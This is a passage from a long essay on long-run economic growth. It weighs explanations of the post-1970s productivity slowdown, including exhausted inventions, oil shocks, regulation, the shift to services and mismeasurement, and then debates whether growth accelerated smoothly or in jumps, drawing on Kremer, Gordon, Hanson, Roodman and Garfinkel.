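Measured research probably grew faster than actual research. Jones notes that official figures leave out much of the effort that goes into new ideas, such as starting a firm, and that most of the research they count is in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers. If total research effort grew by 2% a year instead of 4.2%, 1−φ would be about 1.2. Kremer's estimate of 0.6 is too low, because the share of people doing research clearly rose. The true value for the whole economy is probably somewhere between these two estimates, unless researchers spread out over more products, as Peretto's models assume.

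Growth in the old loop accelerated only if Kremer's exponent, B = λ − θ(1−φ), was above 0, so B provides a test of whether thousands of years of acceleration are compatible with ideas getting harder to find this quickly. The last row of the table uses another pair of values that Jones considers consistent with the evidence from Bloom and colleagues, in which researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

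| | λ | 1−φ | B with land share 1/3 | B with land share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The same, with duplication | 0.75 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

If improvements in technology made ideas harder to find by as much as they do today, growth would still have accelerated if land's share was a tenth, but hardly at all if it was a third. With a share of a third, the 150-fold growth in population up to 1700 required a 5.3-fold improvement in technology, which made ideas 5.3³, or 150, times harder to find. The extra people were only just enough to keep growth at the same rate. With a share of a tenth, technology had to improve only 1.65-fold and ideas became 4.5 times harder to find, so growth could still become 33 times faster.

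Land's historical share was probably between 0.1 and a third. Kremer called a third generous, because landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies did some work besides farming. He gave 0.1 only as an illustration, in an economy where capital's share is 0.3. With the figures from Bloom and colleagues, a land share of 0.2 would make B 0.4, so growth would still accelerate, but more slowly than in the doomsday formula. A share of 0.15 would match Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output.

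Jones and Kremer measure technology differently, which makes the test slightly harder to pass. Jones measures how much technology raises output after people have built more capital in response, while Kremer measures it before they do. If the estimate of 3 uses Jones's measure, B in the second row falls from 0.70 to 0.57 for a land share of 0.1. The column for a land share of a third has no capital, so B doesn't change there.

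Ideas could have been getting harder to find all along, even while growth accelerated. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that research effort used to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. If so, that difficulty alone can't explain why growth stopped accelerating. In the semi-endogenous account, the acceleration stopped because the growth rate of research effort no longer rose with output. Research effort still grew fast enough to keep incomes rising by about 2% a year, but not fast enough to increase that rate.

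## Other explanations of the slowdown since the 1970s

The demographic transition and the growing difficulty of finding ideas both act too slowly to explain why American productivity growth fell within a few years around 1973, recovered in the mid-1990s and fell again around 2005. Economists have blamed these slowdowns on a lack of new inventions as important as electricity, on expensive energy, on regulation, on the shift from goods to services, and on statistics that miss the value of new products. Most studies cover only one of the two slowdowns, and an explanation of the first may not apply to the second.

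*Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) reviews explanations for the later slowdown in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It looks for causes that were large enough to explain the slowdown, that changed no later than productivity growth did, and that were present in every country that slowed down. It would be odd if so many countries slowed at once for unrelated reasons. Because growth had accelerated for so long, it also matters whether a cause explains why growth fell or why it had stopped rising.

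### Inventions that could happen only once

*Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) attributes the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to a cluster of inventions made decades earlier, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, running water and sewers. Many of these inventions brought changes that could happen only once. People moved from the countryside to cities, and homes that had been cold in winter and hot in summer became comfortable all year. Travel went from the speed of horses and sailing ships in 1820 to that of a Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners today fly no faster. Such inventions raise productivity to a higher level, so growth is fast while the economy moves to that level and then slows.

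By Gordon's figures, American output per hour of work grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006, and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016. The middle period includes a recovery that began in the mid-1990s, which he credits to computers and the internet. Offices gave up typewriters, card catalogues and paper forms, and most of that change was complete by 2006. Digital technology did much less for construction, mining, transport or health care, so in his view its boost to growth lasted one decade, compared with the five decades of fast growth before 1970.

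The theory also fits other rich countries. War and depression delayed the adoption of the same inventions in Western Europe and Japan. Productivity there grew very fast between 1950 and 1970, partly because of rebuilding, and then slowed.

The timing fits only if there are long delays between inventions and the productivity growth they cause. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but fast productivity growth began around 1920. Goldin and colleagues describe the economist Paul David's explanation that factories with working steam engines had little reason to scrap them. Electricity took about four decades to replace steam, and the large gains came when firms reorganised whole factories around electric motors. This explanation is convincing for electricity, but if the delay can be anything from ten to forty years, almost any invention can be matched with almost any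 boom.

More basically, nobody has an independent measure of how much an invention matters. Gordon infers that recent inventions matter less, but he does so largely from the slow productivity growth that he wants to explain. Patent counts don't settle the question. The number of patents issued in the United States rose by 28% between 2006 and 2016, more than in the decade before, while productivity growth fell, and Gordon concludes that a typical invention now has less effect. But the 2026 patent study by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues found that the link between firms' patents and their productivity had held fairly steady, which suggests that something else is holding back growth. Goldin and colleagues see no reason why recent technologies should be inferior, since every kind of work depends on information, but they add that the optimists haven't shown that larger gains are coming.

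The economic historian Joel Mokyr, one of those optimists, expects technology to change life in the foreseeable future as much as it has in the century and a half since the American Civil War. Gordon replied that if the foreseeable future means 50 years, productivity would have to grow by 6% a year, three times the average since 1865, which he thought far-fetched. Yet Roodman's hyperbola implies slightly faster growth than that, about 7% a year, for a world economy of its 2019 size.

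Gordon attributes the slowdown to education as well as inventions, citing estimates that rising education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 points in 1980–2005. His earlier paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) lists six "headwinds", including ageing, inequality and debt, that would slow growth even if innovation continued at the pace of the two decades before 2007.

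Gordon's theory accounts for both the fall in growth after 1970 and the unusually fast growth before it. It explains less fully why growth stopped accelerating. If more people find more inventions, the next cluster should have arrived sooner and been larger than the last. Gordon therefore also has to assume that great inventions are becoming rarer or harder to find, and he cites the work of Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity to support this. With that assumption, his theory is no longer a rival to the semi-endogenous account, because it relies on the same mechanism.

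### Expensive oil and flat energy use

In late 1973, Arab oil producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Firms had bought machines, vehicles and buildings designed for cheap fuel. Economists at the time suggested that firms now ran the most fuel-hungry equipment less or scrapped it early, and spent money on adapting to the new prices. Workers would then have had less equipment in use than official capital figures implied.

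The best evidence comes from William Nordhaus, who worked with Alexandra Miltner to compile figures for output and productivity in every American industry from 1947 to 2001. His paper *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (NBER, 2005) compares 1959–73 with 1973–95 and finds the largest slowdowns in pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction. Together with other industries hit by the energy crises, such as electricity, car making and air travel, they accounted for about two thirds of the total slowdown. By one of his measures, the total was 0.69 percentage points a year, so these industries contributed a little under half a point.

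Output also fell sharply in the worst-hit industries, which helps to explain why their productivity fell. A pipeline needs nearly as many workers when it carries less oil, so output per hour drops even without any loss of technical knowledge. Nordhaus's *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown*, which presents these results, compares the energy shocks to an earthquake, with the worst-affected industries near the epicentre.

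The two thirds is probably an upper estimate of energy's contribution, because it includes the whole slowdown in those industries, whatever the cause. Airlines, for example, replaced propeller planes with jets in the late 1950s and the 1960s. That was a one-off gain of the kind Gordon describes, and productivity growth in air travel would have slowed afterwards even with cheap fuel.

The timing of the slowdown fits poorly with the oil explanation. In *The Recent Productivity Slowdown*, published a year before the oil shock, Nordhaus (1972) was already trying to explain why productivity growth had fallen. In his figures, output per hour grew by 3.11% a year in 1948–55, 2.51% in 1955–65 and 1.88% in 1965–71. The last period ended just after a recession, when productivity is usually weak, so the fall may look larger than it was, but some of the slowdown still seems to have begun before 1973.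 The slowdown also continued after oil prices collapsed in 1986, and American productivity growth didn't recover until about 1995.

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall makes a different argument about energy, based on how much people use rather than its price. *Running on Empty* (2021), which presents a chapter of that book, starts with an estimate by the American historian Henry Adams that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or grown about 7% a year. Adams checked this against steamships. An Atlantic liner of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was about right.

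Hall believes this trend goes back some 300 years, to the first steam engines. He splits the 7% into roughly 3% from population growth, 2% from better efficiency and 2% from higher energy use per person. American energy use per person followed the 2% trend fairly well until the 1970s, then stopped growing. According to the government's *How the United States uses energy*, it peaked in the late 1970s, and between 2009 and 2019 it was about the same as in the late 1960s. EIA's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* gives 279 million British thermal units for 2023, equivalent to running about nine one-kilowatt heaters day and night. If use per person had kept growing by 2% a year after its peak, it would now be about two and a half times its peak level.

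According to *Your Book Review*, Hall argues that the failure to switch to nuclear power kept energy use flat, and that flat energy use caused the stagnation. He thinks this is why computers have improved so much while cars and aeroplanes have barely changed.

Energy use per person did flatten, but that may be a result of other changes. People use less energy when it is expensive, when factories move abroad, or when their homes are already warm enough. Hall's explanation fits the decade after 1995 especially poorly, because productivity growth nearly doubled while energy use per person stayed flat. One reader of *Running on Empty* asked whether computing had replaced energy as the source of progress. The reply posted there was that computing has done a great deal for people who work with computers but little for waitresses and truck drivers. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how productivity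 growth in the whole economy sped up without more energy per person.

The oil shock can explain part of a temporary fall in growth. If Hall is right, the fall was more lasting, but his explanation still doesn't account for the end of the acceleration. Growth of 7% a year in usable energy is exponential, so even if it had continued, it would have supported only steady economic growth. For energy to explain hyperbolic growth, energy use itself would need to have grown at an ever faster rate.

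### Regulation

Regulations can slow growth if complying with them takes money that firms would otherwise have spent on better products and methods. Regulations also interact, so a new one may cost more to comply with when thousands already exist.

*Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth* (Dawson and Seater, 2013) measures American regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all the federal government's rules. It estimates that the increase in these rules lowered economic growth by about 2 percentage points a year between 1949 and 2005. This is hard to believe, because two extra points a year would have made the American economy three times as large in 2005, and no other large rich country, whatever its rules, has come near that level of income.

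*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2016) measured regulation more carefully. It used a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules, and a machine-learning program that estimates which industries each part of the rules applies to. This allowed it to compare 22 industries between 1977 and 2012 instead of relying on a single national total. It found that new rules had lowered growth by 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. If the rules had stayed as they were in 1980, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion, or $13,000 per person.

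That estimate depends partly on their choice of growth model. Coffey and colleagues used a type that Pietro Peretto, one of the three, helped to develop, in which researchers spread out over more products as the economy grows. In such a model, a rule that makes firms invest less in improving their products lowers the growth rate permanently. In a semi-endogenous model, the same rule would leave income permanently lower, but growth would eventually return to its old rate. Coffey and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out most of the benefits of rules, such as cleaner air, because output figures don't include them.

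The timing seems to fit the first slowdown well. *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson 2020) shows that the number of pages grew quickly from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, as productivity growth fell, and more slowly in the 1980s and early 1990s. The timing fits the second slowdown less well. That slowdown began in the early 2000s, when the page count was growing much more slowly than in the 1970s, and by 2016 the count's growth was close to its lowest on record. Dawson suggests that the burden may build up over time, but his model doesn't test this.

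Dawson's paper also shows how fragile such estimates are. When he updated the earlier model with revised data and eleven more years, the average effect of regulation on productivity growth fell from almost 2 percentage points a year to 1. The pattern over time changed even more, with the harm from regulation now growing during the 1970s slowdown instead of shrinking. Dawson acknowledges a risk of overfitting, which means giving a model so many adjustable numbers that it matches accidents in the data. The earlier model had 23 of them for 57 years of data, and the new one has 15 for 68 years.

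Other researchers doubt that regulation had much effect. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used the same kind of industry data as Coffey and colleagues and found that rising federal regulation can't explain why the American economy has become less dynamic, for example by producing fewer new firms. Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, notes that more heavily regulated states and industries have, if anything, grown faster, though that could be because governments regulate where there is more activity.

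American rules also can't explain slowdowns elsewhere. Gordon finds that between 1996–2006 and 2006–16, productivity growth fell from 1.5% to 0.6% a year in Western Europe and from 2.5% to 1.5% in the richer economies of East Asia. Perhaps all these countries became over-regulated, or less adventurous, at the same time. The economist Edmund Phelps argued something like this, blaming a decline in innovation since the 1960s on a change in values and institutions. Such broad changes are much harder to measure than pages of rules.

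Regulation could at most explain why growth fell, not why it stopped accelerating. Income growth at the frontier had already stopped rising around 1900, when the US federal government had few rules for business. Growth was also faster in 1950–73 than before the First World War, even though far more rules were in force.

### Services, smaller families and ageing

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that productivity is harder to raise in services than in manufacturing. A factory can make a laptop with half as many workers without the buyer noticing, but a restaurant with half as many waiters has worse service, because customers are paying partly for the staff's attention.

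As goods become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on services. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and by 1% in services. When people spend half their income on each, overall productivity grows by 2%. When three quarters of spending goes to services, it grows by only 1.5%, even though neither sector has slowed down.

The actual effect has been about half as large as in this example. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculated that American productivity would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster between 1947 and 2010 if the shares of different industries had stayed the same. Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, gives a similar figure of 0.2 to 0.25 points for the slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century.

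This is a small part of Vollrath's larger argument about why growth in American income per person fell from 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1% a year in the first two decades of the twenty-first. The table gives his breakdown, as reported in Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*.

| Cause of slower growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
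| Fewer and older workers, shorter hours, schooling levelling off | 0.80 |
| Shift of spending from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Fewer workers and firms replacing less productive ones | 0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to more productive places | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.25 |

The fall in workers per person is the largest part of the first row. The large generation born after the Second World War had smaller families and then began to retire. Vollrath regards this as a success, because families became smaller as women gained access to contraception, college and better jobs. He also sees the shift to services as a success, because people could afford more services only after goods had become cheap.

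Ageing fits the second slowdown well, but not the first. In the 1970s, the same generation was just starting work, and many more women were taking jobs. In Gordon's figures, total hours worked grew by 1.42% a year in 1970–2006, up from 0.89% in 1920–70, so growth in output per person fell by only 0.7 points in the first slowdown, compared with 1.1 for output per hour. In the second, hours grew by only 0.38% a year, and growth in output per person fell by 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 for output per hour.

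The young workers may even have contributed to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. In *The Baby Boomers and the Productivity Slowdown*, Vandenbroucke (2018) points out that people starting work have little experience and few savings, so a rush of them lowers the average skill and equipment per worker.

The main weakness of the services explanation is that productivity growth also fell within individual industries. Goldin and colleagues found that the slowdown after 2005 was widespread, and that shifts between industries explain very little of it except in Germany. Manufacturing was the only industry that contributed substantially in all five countries, and Baumol's argument doesn't explain why it would slow down. The Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* similarly objects that Vollrath doesn't adequately explain why productivity growth is so slow in so many industries.

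The fall in work was also probably not entirely a success. According to a review of Vollrath's book in the Australian magazine Inside Story, the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020. The pandemic probably explains part of that drop, but retirement can't explain much of it, since most people in that age range are too young to retire. Gordon points to the loss of steady jobs for men without a college education and the lack of support for working mothers. In 2016, 82% of Canadian women aged 25 to 54 were in the workforce, compared with 74% in the United States. Canada had cut taxes for two-earner families, subsidised child care and extended paid parental leave.

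The largest item in Vollrath's breakdown is compatible with the demographic account, because both centre on smaller families. In the loop between people and ideas, smaller families eventually mean fewer inventors. Vollrath adds that they also mean fewer workers for each retired person, which lowers income per person even if technology improves as fast as before.

The shift to services is the only cause here that could, in principle, stop acceleration by itself. If productivity in goods kept accelerating, their share of spending would keep shrinking, and growth in the whole economy would increasingly depend on the services whose productivity grows slowest. But an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 points in half a century is much too small to have cancelled a strong acceleration.

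### Growth that the statistics miss

Perhaps productivity growth never slowed and the statistics just stopped capturing it. Many new products, such as social networks and online maps, are free or nearly free, so they add little to measured output however much people enjoy them. Statisticians may also overestimate inflation by treating a better product as merely a more expensive one, which would make output growth look slower than it is.

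Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, first calculated how much output the statistics would have to miss to account for the slowdown. By his broadest measure, productivity growth after 2004 was 0.324 percentage points lower per quarter than in the preceding decade, which compounds to 15% over 43 quarters. Without the slowdown, the American economy would have been about $2.7 trillion larger in 2015, or $8,400 per person. If mismeasurement were the whole explanation, new products would have to give the average American that much unrecorded value every year, on top of any unrecorded value that products already provided in 2004.

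Syverson then ran four tests. First, he compared about 30 rich countries and found that those where digital technology is a larger part of the economy hadn't slowed more than the others. Second, he collected estimates of how much the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most were less than a tenth of the missing $2.7 trillion. The largest, based on a generous value for the time people spend online, was only about a third.

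The third test covered the industries that make digital products and provide digital services. For these industries to account for the missing output, their productivity would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years and their output to grow six times as much as the statistics show.

The fourth used the fact that a country's total income should equal its total output, although statisticians measure the two separately. If companies were paying staff to make things and then giving those things away, measured income should exceed measured output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of output a year after 2004. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, not wages.

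Syverson doesn't consider any one of these tests decisive. The second is probably the most open to dispute, because free things are hard to value. Gordon mentions a later survey by Syverson in which free internet services are worth 0.6 percentage points of growth a year by one plausible method, but less than 0.1 by most methods.

Gordon adds two objections. First, the statistics also missed benefits from earlier inventions. Electric light, running water and the defeat of infectious disease were surely worth more than free websites, so counting everything would make growth before 1970 look even better by comparison. Second, for mismeasurement to explain the changes in growth, measurement would have had to get worse around 1970, better around 1996 and worse again around 2006, by about a percentage point each time. Statisticians' methods were fairly constant over this period and, if anything,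 improved.

Studies from 1981 and 1997 found that measurement errors explained less than a third of the first slowdown. If all of the missing output since 2004 had been produced but not measured, American productivity growth would be 2.8% a year, the same as in 1995–2004. The second slowdown would then be an illusion, but this still wouldn't show that growth had accelerated.

### How large the causes are

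Goldin and colleagues tried to quantify as many causes as they could. American productivity growth fell by 1.61 percentage points, from 2.62% a year before 2006 to about 1% afterwards. The table shows how much of this fall they attribute to each cause and the range they consider plausible.

| Cause | Percentage points a year | Plausible share of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Resources moving less to more productive firms | 0.38 | 3% to 41% |
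| Less new capital per worker: financial crisis | 0.35 | 11% to 33% |
| Less new capital per worker: longer-term trends | 0.35 | 11% to 33% |
| Less benefit from other firms' software, research and know-how | 0.28 | 0% to 25% |
| Mismeasurement | 0.21 | 0% to 25% |
| Slower growth in trade | 0.13 | 0% to 16% |
| Skills and experience of workers | −0.01 | −10% to 22% |
| Total | 1.70 | 15% to 195% |

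The total matches the slowdown closely, but mostly by luck. Given the ranges of the estimates, the causes could explain anything from a small part of the slowdown to almost twice its size. When Goldin and colleagues applied similar methods to France and Japan, the estimated effects added up to only about half of the French slowdown and two and a half times the Japanese one. Some causes also overlap. Firms invest less when they expect slow growth, as Gordon points out, so low investment is partly a result of the slowdown.

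The table has no row for weaker inventions because Goldin and colleagues found no way to estimate their effect. It also has no rows for regulation or energy. An explanation missing from the table may therefore be important but hard to measure.

The second slowdown may already be ending. Çakır Melek and Gallin report in *The Future of U.S. Productivity* that American productivity grew by an average of 2.6% a year between spring 2023 and autumn 2024, more than twice as fast as in the decade before the pandemic. Six quarters are too few to establish a trend, and some economists regard the recovery as an ordinary swing of the business cycle. If the faster growth lasts, it will be stronger evidence against explanations based on permanent limits, such as Gordon's, than against those based on the financial crisis.

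### A small fall and a much larger missing rise

Nearly all of these estimates concern a fall in American growth of about one percentage point, or about two across both slowdowns. Over the long run, such falls look like fluctuations around the steady 2% a year that Jones describes.

Adding one or two points back to annual growth would make up for only a small part of the missing acceleration. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. If it had quadrupled again over the twentieth, it would have reached 8%, which is 6 points above the long-run American average.

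According to Davidson, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the trend had continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades, in about 2041 on Roodman's curve. The slowdown of the 1970s ended an unusually fast boom and brought world growth down to the curve's pace. Growth fell clearly behind the curve only after 2000.

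The setbacks in these explanations could compound, but compounding had little effect by 2019. If growth depends on the size of the economy, losing a percentage point of growth each year leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly still. Over a long enough period, this could delay the acceleration by decades. In 2019, though, world output was only about 8% below the curve. For an economy of that size, the growth equation still gives about 7% a year, and actual growth was about 3%. Even if the whole world had suffered both American slowdowns in full, undoing them would close only about half of that gap.

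Some of these explanations can therefore be right even if the demographic account is also right. Oil prices may have helped to lower productivity growth in the 1970s, and the end of the computer boom may have lowered it again after 2005. In both cases, productivity growth fell from a rate that had stopped rising decades earlier, after higher output stopped leading to larger populations in the richest countries.

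## Whether there was a smooth trend to leave

The explanations so far assume that growth had been speeding up gradually until something stopped it. But perhaps the growth rate only jumped a few times and stayed roughly steady in between. Steady growth since about 1900 would then be normal, and economists would have to explain the last jump instead of why acceleration stopped.

Both sides agree that the world economy grows far faster now than it did before 1700. They disagree about whether growth sped up smoothly, and most of the figures that could settle this are guesses.

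### Hanson's growth modes

According to Roodman, the economist Robin Hanson was the first to model world output, rather than just population, over such a long period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used De Long's estimates from 10,000 BCE onward and newer figures for earlier times, going back 2 million years. He described the whole series with a few exponential curves. Each curve represents a growth mode, a kind of economy with its own constant growth rate.

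An economy's growth rate can rise even if each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. Suppose a farming sector of size 1,000 grows by 0.1% a year and an industrial sector of size 1 grows by 2%. After 200 years, industry is only 4% of the economy, and the economy's growth rate is 0.18%. After 400 years, industry is almost two thirds of the economy, and the growth rate is 1.3%. After 600 years, the growth rate is almost 2% and has almost stopped rising.

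The table shows the version Hanson preferred.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this version, the modes interact rather than simply adding up. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it took over quickly, while industry and farming helped each other, which made the change to industry slower. When Hanson simply added the modes together, he needed a fourth mode that doubled every 58 years, and he couldn't match it to any known kind of economy.

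The average error of the preferred version is 1.7%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the three modes should fit better, because they have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three.

Hanson calculated that if growth sped up again by a factor similar to those of past changes in growth mode, each more than a hundredfold, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range rests on three changes: from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters, from hunting to farming, and from farming to industry. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and he suggested only that the change might come within a century.

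The industrial mode hasn't behaved as predicted either. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year. In the model, growth is halfway to that rate when industry becomes the largest mode, so it should have been about 5.5% in 2020 and rising. Actual growth in 2019 was about 3%. The slowdown since the 1970s is therefore a puzzle for Hanson's model too, as Christiano pointed out in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

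Over the long run, the modes are also closer to a hyperbola than they seem. By Hanson's figures, output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled about eight times. In the farming era, output doubled 7.6 times, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. The growth rate therefore rose in steps, but almost in proportion to the size of the economy, with a growth exponent B of about 0.9. If more modes followed this pattern, each would end so much sooner than the last that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Roodman concluded that such a series would also lead to a singularity.

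Hanson suggested that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, growth would still depend on size, but through thresholds.

### A single transition

Ben Garfinkel leans towards a simpler history. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and the discussion below it, he argues that the growth rate may have risen just once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, because growth began to work differently. He suspects that growth before then was too irregular to fit a smooth curve and only stayed below some rough limit.

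Economists have built many models of such a change. Roodman lists about a dozen with two types of production, including Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's "Malthus to Solow" (2002). In that model, one way of producing things needs land and the other doesn't. Both improve at constant rates, but the one that doesn't need land improves faster, though at first it is so unproductive that nobody uses it.

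Suppose the landless method starts at a hundredth of the productivity it needs to be worth using, and gains 1% a year on the traditional one. For about 460 years, the economy grows at its old slow rate. Then the landless method becomes worth using, most work moves to it over a few generations, and growth settles at a higher rate. The acceleration ends when the move is complete, without needing a separate cause.

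This model's weakness is that it takes both rates of improvement as given, so it doesn't explain why people would keep improving a method for centuries before anyone used it, or why modern growth is 2% and not some other rate. Roodman objects more generally that standard growth models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes it. Once every input depends on output, the models almost never produce steady growth.

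Garfinkel's own case is mainly historical. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress. That is odd if inventions came mainly from having more people. China's population did more than double in the eighteenth century, but largely because farmers planted maize and potatoes on land too poor for rice or wheat.

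The loop between people and ideas applies to the world as a whole, though, and doesn't predict which country will industrialise first. Christiano added that over ten thousand years, a difference of a few centuries between two regions is noise. He first thought China would have industrialised soon after Europe anyway. Garfinkel replied that economic historians see few signs of this, and cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. Christiano accepted that China's surge was probably temporary, but still thought the country might have industrialised within another 500 or 1,000 years.

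Garfinkel also listed ways industrial societies differed from farming ones. In farming societies, for example, most people worked the land and had no education, and nearly all energy came from plants and animals. Christiano objected that a long list makes a jump harder to explain, because all these things would have to change at about the same time. If they changed at different times, growth would speed up gradually.

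The economic historian Robert Allen offers a reason they might have changed together. Expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, which in turn encouraged organised research. Allen's account explains a lot about Britain, but it starts with a trade boom that was already speeding up growth, and Christiano thought this earlier acceleration was most of what needed explaining.

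### Whether growth was already rising before 1700

Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate had risen with population by fitting the growth equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding later dates one at a time. The exponent B was not clearly above 0 until he included data from about 1750. With data up to 1700, its plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer periods more weight put B above 0 for most of these end dates, but that result depended largely on the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning.

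Kremer's regression over the whole of history, including modern data, can't distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump. Garfinkel pointed out that an invented history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce an exponent clearly above 0.

Roodman replied mainly that the question, as with Kremer's regression, is whether B is above 0 rather than whether it is 1. The range up to 1700 excludes 1 and narrowly excludes Roodman's estimate of 0.55, but it includes both 0 and 0.4. Population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so the growth rate would have risen more than sevenfold if B were 0.4 and not at all if B were 0. Garfinkel agreed that B above 0 was the more important hypothesis.

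Roodman also objected to judging a curve by how close it looks to the data. Anyone can draw a line of any shape and call its distance from the data error. To compare two curves properly, a modeller has to state how the errors should behave and then check whether they do, so Hanson's average errors are not enough.

Roodman's model does specify how its errors should behave, and it partly fails the check, because outcomes above its predictions cluster in the nineteenth century and outcomes below them cluster after 1960. He conceded that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". The model does worse when fitted to data from 1 million BCE onwards, giving a 97.8% chance that humanity would never take off. He suspects that the arrival of language changed how growth works, so even the leading smooth-curve model may have to leave out one jump.

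Christiano favored the smooth curve because it is simpler. Three exponential curves have more constants to adjust, and each extra constant makes any particular version less likely before anyone looks at the data. He also thought the three curves fitted the period after 1500 terribly. Roodman added that he knew of no simple equations in which the state of the economy produces occasional jumps. Taken literally, Hanson's curves imply that the beginnings of industry already existed 2 million years ago and took a long time to become visible.

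Garfinkel answered that a hyperbola is often the simplest curve for anything whose growth rate has recently risen, and that extending it often gives a bad forecast. He also saw no reason why the centuries of transition should look like a sum of exponentials. Simplicity is a fair reason to start with the smooth curve, but we still need evidence about what happened before 1700.

### The ancient figures

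Most of the long population series draw on McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows how little evidence supports many of the atlas's figures. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet they gave population figures back to 400 BCE. They estimated that England gained 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century. They gave about a third of countries the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000.

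Other series provide little confirmation. Newberry reviewed six of them in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found that few, if any, were independent. Scholars usually made small changes to earlier estimates, which were often revisions of still older ones. Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman used, revised fewer than a quarter of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000.

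McEvedy and Jones also chose some figures to fit a curve. They defended their world total for the year 1, which was 100 million below the total for the year 1000, partly because it suited the exponential rise they thought everyone accepted. This low total makes growth look slower before the year 1 and faster after it, which adds to the apparent acceleration.

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. In the data Kremer used, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and about 425 million in 1500, so it grew by 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 231 million, 36% higher, growth was 0.041% a year in both periods and did not accelerate. The error range that Roodman took from HYDE, a database built for environmental research, is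 75% either way for that date.

Christiano provisionally accepted that the data can't show whether growth accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1500. He didn't think this favoured jumps, because the slow growth between the year 1 and 1500, one of the main pieces of evidence against the smooth curve, is no more reliable than the rest of the data.

Researchers who fill the gap between two estimates by assuming constant growth also make the trend look exponential, whatever really happened. Roodman avoided HYDE's population figures partly for this reason. His own income figures have a similar weakness, because he filled some gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. World income per person in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left the surviving Europeans richer.

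Radiocarbon dates provide evidence independent of the atlas. Archaeologists count how many human remains, pieces of charcoal and other traces date from each period, on the assumption that more people leave more of them. Garfinkel looked at published graphs for several regions. Most show the population rising sharply within a few thousand years, often when intensive farming began, and then levelling off or falling. During these spurts, growth was about as fast as in the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500.

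That fits badly with growth proportional to population, because growth should then have been far slower when there were so few people. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. But Garfinkel hadn't analysed the data statistically, and he put the chance that they were useless for this purpose at about one in three. They might mislead because old remains decay, and because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. Christiano added that a smooth model with random shocks produces similar-looking spurts. Regions also took off at different times, so the world total could have risen more smoothly than any single region's.

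### A slower curve before 1700

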